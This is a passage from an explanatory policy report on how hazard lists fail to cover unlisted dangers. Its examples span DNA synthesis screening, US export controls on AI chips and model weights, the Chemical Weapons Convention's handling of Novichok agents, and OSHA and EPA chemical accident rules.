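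Officials replied that the new policy is clearer than what it replaced. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued some categories of research are too risky to pursue. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and lets reviewers weigh medical benefits against possible harm.

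The policy addresses some of the criticism by counting an outcome as a possibility only if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But it gives no figure for a non-trivial likelihood or a substantial risk, so two competent committees could classify the same project differently. Diver's two medical examiners had the same problem with a pilot who might pose an "unreasonable risk". Much will depend on the guidance that funding agencies write. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, so nobody yet knows whether the definition will help them identify unforeseen dangers or mainly deter useful work.

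### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who can order a pathogen's genome may not need a sample from a registered laboratory. Companies that make DNA therefore screen their orders, and their screening rules have similarly moved from naming organisms towards describing what sequences do.

ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes the early changes to the screening advice. In 2010 HHS advised suppliers to look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs unique to agents on the select agent list or the export control list. In 2023 it widened the definition of a sequence of concern to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a listed agent. It also cut the recommended length to 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and extended the advice to RNA and single-stranded DNA.

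The definition had taken 13 years to change, and HHS then asked suppliers to adopt the wider version "as soon as it is practical to do so". The new definition did not immediately change what suppliers could screen for, because of the problem that the National Research Council described. A supplier can look up a listed organism, but somebody has to establish which sequences from unlisted organisms contribute to disease, and many have harmless uses. In November 2025 EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, was still urging the government to move beyond lists of regulated organisms within 18 months.

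The advice of 2010 and 2023 was voluntary. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the framework that followed, which required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers who screen their orders. The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that framework too. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

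The earlier framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the new policy replaces this with outside checks. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. Each supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory must generally block any job that the software has not authorised. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

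NIST will maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, and its staff will test whether screening software can be fooled. This could shorten the revision lag, since NIST can probably update software faster than HHS can complete a rulemaking. It also makes coverage of new hazards depend on NIST's budget, because the policy makes the agency's duties subject to available funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommended building on NIST's tests of what screening software can detect, and warned that the rules must adapt as the technology changes.

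The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, however dangerous the sequence they order. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little commercial reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Bipartisan bills were before both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

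## How do export and chemical weapons controls reach items that nobody listed?

Most exports that could help to build a weapon also have ordinary uses, so a list of everything a weapons programme might buy would include much of what industry produces. The United States therefore backs up a detailed hazard list with catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items depending on who will use them and for what. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead relies on a general prohibition of chemical weapons and uses its lists mainly to direct inspections.

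### How an exporter classifies an item

The Commerce Control List covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, along with some firearms and other arms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains it. An exporter works through these steps, most of which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item*:

1. Confirm that the Export Administration Regulations apply. They cover nearly everything of American origin.
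2. Look for an entry that describes the item. Each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and 090 for the specific entry. The exporter can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out from the technical specifications, or ask BIS for an official answer.
3. Compare the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or crime control, with a chart of destination countries. The same item may need a licence for one country and not for another.
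4. Check whether an exception removes the need for a licence.
5. Check the intended use and user against a separate set of prohibitions.

An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry gets the label EAR99. Closely related items can be classified differently. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, a rifle's iron sights and butt plate are EAR99, while a detachable magazine for 17 rounds has its own entry. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official, put EAR99 items at more than 95% of American exports.

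EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence but, unlike a microbe missing from the select agent lists, they remain subject to the regulations. They still have to pass the last step, and most of the methods for controlling unlisted hazards depend on that requirement.

### Revising the list by consensus

Many entries come from agreements between governments, because a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was founded in 1996 and has 42 member states. It replaced CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc.

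A member proposes a change to the Wassenaar lists, technical experts from the member states discuss it over several months, and a plenary meeting in December decides. Every state has to agree, so any one can block a new entry. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 members have found it much harder to agree on significant additions. The lists have no legal force, so each government must write the changes into national law.

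In October 2020, the United States adopted six of the changes agreed in December 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) adopted the rest in March 2021, revising 22 entries. The changes thus took 10 to 15 months to go from agreement to American law, not counting the time members had spent recognising a hazard and negotiating over it.

### Controls on the use and the user

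American officials realised in the 1970s that a list could not stop a weapons programme from buying common goods. In the early 1980s they introduced a catch-all control for nuclear uses. It did not cover chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and around the time of the 1991 Gulf War officials discovered that Iraq had been using unsophisticated dual-use goods to make all three.

The White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990. According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1990), it placed worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that could be used to make weapons. It also required a licence for any export that might be related to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons, and introduced penalties for Americans who knowingly took part in missile or chemical weapons projects. The initiative therefore both lengthened the list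 and added a catch-all for unlisted items. The nuclear catch-all had existed for most of a decade by then, but officials extended the idea to other weapons only after evidence from Iraq persuaded them.

The catch-all also made it easier to shorten the list. Nilsson reported that the department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, after the end of the Cold War had led to many items being removed from control. Later rules extended the catch-all method to other dangers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), for example, extended controls to certain military-intelligence uses and users.

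Controls on unlisted items depend on what the exporter knows, and by 2000 "knowing" included having reason to believe that an item would serve a prohibited use. Officials publish examples of warning signs, or "red flags". One example, from Nilsson, is a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

### Are catch-all controls too uncertain?

Exporters objected to the new duty from the start, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Options for Enhancing Export Controls* (1994), written for Congress, recorded. Companies said they would have to set up costly programmes to investigate their customers, in effect doing intelligence work for the government. They also said that honest firms would run legal risks while criminal ones would not apply for licences. Many exporters had never heard of the rule, and those who complied lost business to those who did not.

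The National Association of Manufacturers proposed replacing the knowledge test with a single published list of every controlled product, country and end user, so that exporters could look up whether a sale was controlled. In Diver's terms for administrative rules, the manufacturers wanted transparency and were willing to accept that the list would miss some dangerous sales.

Defenders of the test replied with an example from Iraq, which had tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic devices. Without the test, a supplier that realised a military research centre was buying unlisted parts for calutrons would have no duty to tell anyone. A complete public list of suspect buyers would also alert those buyers, who could change their names or set up new front companies. The list might expose intelligence sources or accuse an innocent firm.

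In December 1993 the Commerce Department tried to reduce the uncertainty by telling exporters in guidance that they need not verify a customer's statements unless there was a red flag. If there was one, they had to inquire, and they could not protect themselves by avoiding bad news. The Office of Technology Assessment found no sign that the government had penalised any firm for failing to apply for a licence in such a case. That should have reassured exporters, but it also raises doubts about how much the duty changed behaviour, because a rule that officials never enforce will mostly influence sellers who are already careful.

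The office described a compromise that would have limited the knowledge test to a published list of products that were useful to weapons programmes but did not normally need a licence. This would have made compliance easier, but an unforeseen item would have been on neither list.

### Letters to individual companies

Officials can also use their own information to require a licence. When the catch-all controls began, exporters complained that they could not tell which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with what became known as the "is informed" process. Under regulations from 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), could tell exporters, by individual notice or by amending the regulations, that specified items for specified users needed a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. If goods are already on their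 way when the notice arrives, BIS requires the exporter to stop until it has a licence.

A government can require a licence for an unlisted item by sending the exporter a letter. The government then has to spot the hazard instead of the exporter, and the letter takes effect much faster than a new list entry. On 26 August 2022, US officials told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed licences to export its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. The rule that listed such chips came out six weeks later.

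A letter binds only the company that receives it. In the early 1990s, firms complained that they had lost customers to competitors who had received no warning. Commerce officials admitted that they had sometimes informed firms selectively and promised to improve.

### Temporary entries and emerging technologies

In 2012 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for unlisted items that it wants to control quickly. Commerce can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) explains that this decision does not rest on the item's technical characteristics and that exporters cannot appeal it. The entry normally lapses after a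 year unless officials extend it or move the item to a permanent entry. In the meantime, officials are supposed to seek agreement with other countries or settle on a longer-term control.

McBride and Palmeri noted that BIS did not expect to use the category often. One of the few items BIS added was software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite and other geospatial images automatically, which it restricted in January 2020. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended* reports that BIS later extended the entry. The category gives officials more time to write a proper entry, but only after someone has noticed the item.

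Congress tried to make that search systematic with the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018, which required an interagency process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies" (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics.

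By October 2020 the Commerce Department counted 37 emerging technologies that it had brought under control:

| Date of rule | Technologies added | Where governments had agreed them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5, including an entry for post-quantum cryptography | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| June 2020 | 26, of which 24 were precursor chemicals | Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports |
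| October 2020 | 6, including software for designing chip-making masks | Wassenaar Arrangement |

All 37 had come through existing international groups, so they are not evidence that the new process was finding hazards the old one would have missed. One of the June 2020 additions was the virus that causes MERS, a respiratory disease doctors identified in 2012. BIS did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020, and in 2022 it stopped trying to distinguish them from emerging ones.

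Some of this slowness was deliberate. The Act required officials to consider whether other countries already had a technology and whether controls would harm American research, and industry had argued against broad categories such as "artificial intelligence". Officials had a mandate to look ahead, but they still had to describe each item precisely before listing it.

### AI chips and the problem of thresholds

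In the chip controls of October 2022, officials moved quickly and described the controlled items with numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the controls are meant to limit China's ability to develop advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including with AI models trained on advanced chips.

A chip needed a licence for China if it met two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 for computing power. The score multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

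312 × 16 = 4,992

It also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023. Both were legal to sell without a licence, although the H800's computing power was more than three times the threshold.

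The October 2023 revision dropped the data rate. The list now covered data-centre chips with a "total processing performance" score of 4,800 or more, calculated in much the same way as before. To stop designers from dividing the same power among smaller chips, officials added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a score of at least 1,600 were also covered if their density was at least 5.92. A lower tier, which generally required advance notice to BIS, began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

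The general effective date was 17 November 2023, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia to comply at once. The company then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 fell just below both sets of limits for the lower tier, which did not measure memory speed. It was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished AI model. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists three further rules on chips and chip-making between December 2024 and January 2025, and the H20 remained on sale through all of them. In April 2025 officials sent Nvidia another letter, which extended the controls to the H20 and chips that matched its memory or connection speeds.

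Another way around the list, besides changing the chip, was for a Chinese company to rent listed chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. In November 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to shipments for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated, but this did not clearly cover a foreign data centre that owned the chips and sold computing time.

| Way around the control | Gap opened | Gap closed | Length |
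|---|---|---|---|
| Full computing power, slower connections (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October to November 2023 | 12 to 13 months |
| Less computing power, fast memory (H20) | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| Renting listed chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

These gaps were much shorter than the nine years that SARS spent off the select agent list. But a chip designer, unlike a virus, can respond to the rules by starting work on a compliant product as soon as the thresholds appear. Nvidia did this legally. With a numerical threshold, companies know exactly what they may sell, which is commercially valuable, but they also know how little they need to change.

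### Model weights and the position in late 2026

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The entry, 4E091, was part of a wider rule on AI exports called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of certain unpublished models, identified by the amount of computing used to train them. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the rule also had a red flag for American cloud providers that train an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then hand over the weights.

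The control never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Its removal probably leaves the end-use and end-user controls as the main restriction on sending unpublished weights abroad.

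The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the November 2023 headquarters requirement to another section of the regulations, so the rule's withdrawal left exporters unsure whether that older requirement had been suspended too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance that settled the question about a year later. Officials had not meant to create this uncertainty, and no new technology had caused it.

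Meanwhile, the government relaxed its policy on some chips that were plainly on the list. President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200, as *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so officials were by then measuring memory speed too. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. A Chinese buyer's access to the chip now depends on licensing policy, however complete the list is.

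The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) added a catch-all for computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, even if the data centre is in a friendly country. This control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but excludes American companies that meet reporting requirements.

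"Significant" has a number too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as a combined total processing performance above 12,000,000, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centres that operate as one are counted together, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by spreading chips over linked sites. The requirement also applies if a data centre begins serving such a customer after the chips arrive. This makes it harder to evade than the 2022 chip thresholds, because it covers how the chips are used after the sale. Providers can still stay under the threshold, however, and a Chinese company might rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected providers. Morrison Foerster also describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote access as contestable, so the 49-month gap may have been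 partly a gap in enforcement.

### A treaty that prohibits by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose rather than by a list. It covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes, and the ingredients for making it. Any of these is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protective research, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

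The criterion covers both common chemicals and new ones. Chlorine purifies drinking water and is on none of the treaty's lists, but the treaty bans filling a bomb with it. The treaty also bans any newly invented nerve agent as a weapon, even before the agent is listed.

The lists, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects in industry. Schedule 1 contains agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and VX, and has the strictest controls. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. States must also declare plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals above a threshold, generally 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A small secret laboratory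 could make a few kilograms of a nerve agent, enough to kill a great many people, and remain far below either threshold.

### What the Novichok agents revealed

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. The agents remained off the schedules. Ahead of the treaty's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers mentioned the reports but said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Some governments were also reluctant to discuss the structures openly, because a public entry in the schedules might help others make the agents.

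In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess died that summer after coming into contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain held Russia responsible, and Russia denied it.

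The general prohibition covered the Novichok attack, so Britain did not need a schedule entry to call it a breach of the treaty. Inspectors had missed the agent because they checked the destruction of what Russia declared, and no schedule entry directed routine industrial inspections to Novichoks. A state must declare all its chemical weapons, scheduled or not, so a listing would not have stopped a determined government from hiding them. But it would have required states to declare small-scale production and given companies and customs officers a specific chemical to look for. The treaty also allows a member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but no state had ever done so.

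Members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first addition to the treaty's schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and about 12 years after Mirzayanov's book. The drafters defined some entries as families of molecules to cover closely related chemicals.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. The OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the Novichoks on the treaty's schedules, but not itself listed. The Novichok entries were less than three months old when he was poisoned. The agent was still a chemical weapon under the treaty, because the general purpose criterion applies regardless of the exact molecule.

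## What did fixed chemical lists miss in plant accidents?

US accident law for chemical plants also relies on lists of substances. These lists largely determine which plants must run a detailed safety programme, which is a bigger role than the schedules have in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Two rules and two lists

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. OSHA then began work on its Process Safety Management standard. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress required both that standard and a rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA issued its standard in 1992. The EPA followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program rule, which aims to protect the public and the environment as well as workers.

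EPA's rule, like OSHA's, applies to processes that hold a listed chemical above a set quantity. OSHA's threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds and EPA's is 2,500 pounds, so a process with 2,000 pounds falls under OSHA's rule but not EPA's. OSHA also covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, while EPA lists them one by one.

OSHA requires a 14-part programme for each covered process. A team must analyse all the chemical hazards of the process, including those of unlisted substances. The employer must also compile data on the chemicals, train staff and review any change to the process. EPA requires much the same, plus an estimate of the worst possible release and a plan submitted to the agency.

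*Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the Chemical Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains how OSHA chose the chemicals on its list. OSHA listed 137 chemicals, 38 of them because they were highly reactive. It took those 38 from a National Fire Protection Association handbook that rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability, and included only those rated 3 or 4. OSHA used the 1975 edition, so this part of the list was already 17 years old when the standard came out.

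The Association had designed the ratings for emergency crews. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself and how it reacts with water, but not how it behaves at high temperature or in contact with other chemicals. EPA listed no substances on the basis of reactivity. Congress had told the agency to take reactivity into account, but EPA decided it had "insufficient technical information for developing criteria for identifying reactive substances".

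### What the 2002 study found

The Board searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports, for serious accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. It left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacturing and ordinary fires. It found 167 accidents that happened between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither rule covered.

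| Chemicals involved in the 167 accidents | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 30% | 20% |
| Not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

The share outside OSHA's rule could be from 50% to 70%, depending on the undetermined cases. The Chemical Safety Board could check only the chemicals, not whether a process held enough of them to qualify. It also compared all 167 accidents with the lists, even those that happened before the rules existed. The figures therefore measure the lists' coverage and are of little use for judging how well the rules worked in covered plants. The Board's *Incident Data* (2003) adds that 167 is almost certainly an undercount and warns against using the data to infer accident rates or trends.

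Unlisted chemicals vastly outnumber listed ones, so they would be expected in many accidents. These data can't show whether an unlisted chemical is more or less dangerous than a listed one without a count of how many processes use each kind. It is also unknown how many of the 108 people a wider rule would have saved, since 30% of the accidents involved chemicals that OSHA's rule does cover.

In more than 90% of the accidents, the dangerous reaction had already been described in published literature. The Board had information about causes for only 37 accidents, and the hazard was previously unknown in just one of them. Chemists generally knew about these reactions, but the people running the plants often did not, or had not worked out how severe the consequences could be.

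### Why a longer list would not have been enough

In April 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers. Water had probably leaked into a blender containing aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite. The handbook rated the two chemicals 1 and 2, too low for OSHA's list, but a safety data sheet from Napp's customer rated their mixture 3.

Six labour unions petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision and proposed, among other changes, adding the chemicals rated 1 and 2. The Chemical Safety Board later found from its data that even a list of every chemical rated from 1 to 4 would include fewer than half of those involved in the 167 accidents. About a fifth of the accidents involved chemicals rated 0, meaning normally stable even in a fire, and over a third involved chemicals missing from the Association's published ratings.

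Whitehall Leather, a Michigan company, had an accident of this kind in 1999. A supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for another chemical and sent the driver to unload it into a tank of ferrous sulfate. The two reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical had a rating, and the danger came only from mixing them.

Listing combinations instead would quickly become unmanageable. The handbook covered 325 chemicals, a tiny fraction of those in industrial use, and even these can form tens of thousands of pairs:

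325 × 324 ÷ 2 = 52,650

That figure leaves out mixtures of three or more chemicals and counts each pair only once, although the danger also depends on temperature, pressure, concentration, quantity and impurities. Incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the accidents. Runaway reactions, which generate heat faster than the equipment can remove it, caused another 35%. Only a quarter of the accidents began in reactor vessels, so a rule covering only reactors would have missed most of them too.

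### Four accidents at the edge of the lists

In February 1999 an explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed five people while the company was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine. The chemical was on OSHA's list but not on EPA's, although one of the dead worked for a neighbouring business.

In December 2007, a reactor making a petrol additive at T2 Laboratories in Florida overheated and exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. Neither list included the sodium metal or the methylcyclopentadiene in the reactor, or covered the reaction between sodium and the solvent at high temperature.

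In April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. The company had filed a plan with EPA for its ammonia tanks, but ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's or OSHA's list of chemicals covered by accident-prevention rules.

In December 2020 a dryer exploded at Optima Belle in West Virginia, killing a worker and forcing people within two miles to stay indoors for more than four hours. The dryer held a chlorinated isocyanurate, a compound that neither rule covered. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists this lack of coverage among the safety problems the board found.

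Adding one chemical to the list could have brought the ammonium nitrate at West or the compound at Optima Belle under the rules. The hazard at T2 came from the recipe, so listing one ingredient would have covered the process only by luck. Listing was not enough at Concept Sciences, which failed to evaluate the hazard of hydroxylamine properly even though the chemical was on OSHA's list. The company was aiming for a 50% solution, but the last reading before the explosion was 86%, and hydroxylamine can explode at about 85%.

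### Other ways to decide who is covered

The Board considered several replacements for the list of reactive chemicals. One was for OSHA to define a class of "highly reactive substances", including mixtures, much as it already defines flammable liquids. New Jersey was considering such a test in 2002. It would have covered a process if the reaction released at least 100 calories per gram, roughly the heat needed to bring the same weight of ice-cold water to the boil, and if the process held enough material to cause a damaging blast 100 metres away. This kind of test can cover a mixture that nobody has thought to list. It works less well if an unexpected contaminant gets in, because someone has to know what is in the tank to calculate the heat.

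Coverage could also depend on the hazard analysis. The regulator would select companies by industry, accident history or size and require each to analyse its reactions. The full rule would apply wherever the analysis showed that a catastrophe was possible. At present, the list comes first and the analysis second. Companies would have an obvious reason to find that no catastrophe is possible, so the regulator would need enough chemists to check their analyses.

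The third option was to require safety cases, an idea the Board took from European rules. Those rules also used a list of chemicals and a class of flammables to decide which sites had to write one, so moving to safety cases would not by itself solve the problem of which sites to cover.

In the end, the Board asked OSHA to use "objective criteria" to extend its standard to dangerous combinations of chemicals and process conditions, but did not insist on any one method. It also asked OSHA to require every covered plant to examine reactive hazards explicitly. It asked EPA to make similar changes and to seek new powers from Congress if necessary, because EPA believed the Clean Air Act required it to list substances individually.

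### What happened to the recommendation

OSHA had been considering the problem for years by then. After jointly investigating the Napp explosion, OSHA and EPA recommended in 1997 that both agencies review their lists. OSHA put the issue on its agenda in May 2001 and removed it that December.

OSHA's head, John Henshaw, also rejected the Board's proposal, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*. OSHA would instead offer guidance to industry and use the workplace general duty clause for reactive hazards that the standard did not cover. When the magazine asked how often OSHA had used either tool against such hazards, the official who coordinated the standard said this was very difficult to answer. EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives Unacceptable* reported that the Board had classed an OSHA response as unacceptable for the first time.

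In December 2013, eight months after the West explosion, OSHA asked for public comments on possible changes to the standard, including coverage of reactive hazards. It also began collecting better accident data, the subject of a separate 2002 recommendation. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of October 2021 closed that recommendation as acceptably met, after about 18 years.

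In July 2023, after investigating Optima Belle, the Board issued a new recommendation that repeats most of the wording of its main request and updates the technical references. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes it as a replacement for the earlier one. The Board closed the earlier request, but 28 years after the Napp explosion it was still recommending action on the same gap.

### Industry's case for voluntary guidance

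The American Petroleum Institute and the trade group now called the American Chemistry Council opposed the unions' petition in 1996. They argued that a wider standard would greatly increase costs, much of the increase falling on small businesses, without substantial benefits. They had looked at several ways of regulating reactive chemicals and thought each was technically difficult and expensive.

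Industry groups also enforced their own codes to some extent. The Council's members had to take part in its Responsible Care programme, which included a process safety code. The National Association of Chemical Distributors required outside audits and expelled 20 companies in three years for failing to comply with its code. This approach gets some support from the finding that most of the dangerous reactions were already in the literature, since better guidance might have been enough to get the information to the plants.

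However, the information was available and companies were not making full use of it. Five of the nine companies that answered a question in the Chemical Safety Board's survey considered computer tools for predicting reactions "not valuable". One company had a database of more than 60,000 test results, but firms rarely shared such data, partly because of trade secrets and fear of liability. No industry code had specific requirements for reactive hazards, and about 30% of the accidents happened outside chemical manufacturing. One trade association also left Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme, and the Board closed its request to strengthen that association's code as no longer applicable, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2015).

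### The general duty in the Clean Air Act

Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act imposes a general duty that should, in principle, fill most of these gaps. It applies to anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores a listed chemical or "any other" extremely hazardous substance. They must identify the hazards of an accidental release with appropriate techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the harm if a release occurs. The duty has no minimum quantity. According to a Senate report on the law, a substance can count as extremely hazardous because of its reactivity even if it is not on any list.

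EPA can enforce the duty before an accident as well as after one. If it finds an imminent and substantial danger, it can order the owner to act. By 2002 it had used that power only once for a reactive hazard. The Board noted that no industry standard existed for managing reactive hazards, so EPA had no accepted benchmark for judging a plant. OSHA had the same difficulty with its own general duty, which also requires it to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard.

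EPA has since used the clause regularly against cold stores and food plants whose refrigeration systems hold less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, the threshold for its main rule. Ammonia is a listed chemical with well-established industry standards. These cases show that EPA can use the clause to address small quantities of a familiar hazard, but they are weak evidence that it can do the same for an unfamiliar reaction. They also fit Black's prediction, drawn from British finance, that regulators with broad powers may prefer familiar cases.

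EPA's list has been as hard to change as OSHA's. In an October 2022 letter, the Chemical Safety Board (2022) told EPA that the board's request to cover reactive hazards was its oldest open recommendation to the agency, and again asked EPA to list ammonium nitrate. Most of the recent debate has been about what covered plants must do. EPA tightened those requirements in 2017, repealed several of the changes in 2019 and tightened the requirements again in March 2024.

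In February 2026 EPA proposed to loosen its Risk Management Program rules again. It took comments until 11 May, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The proposal's entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists savings to industry of roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. According to the same entry, the proposal would not address accidental releases of substances the rule does not already regulate.

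## What can a regulator enforce under a general duty to protect workers?

When OSHA declined to extend its chemical process standard, it said it would use the general duty clause against reactive hazards the standard doesn't cover. How well the clause can fill such gaps depends largely on what OSHA must prove when an employer contests a citation.

The clause is section 5(a)(1) of the workplace safety Act that Congress passed in 1970. It covers only "recognized hazards" that are causing or are likely to cause death or serious injury to employees. An employer can contest a citation before an administrative law judge, then before the independent, three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), and finally in a federal appeals court.

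### What OSHA has to prove

Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, sets out the four elements that courts have required for decades:

1. something about the workplace or the work was hazardous;
2. the employer, or its industry in general, recognised the danger;
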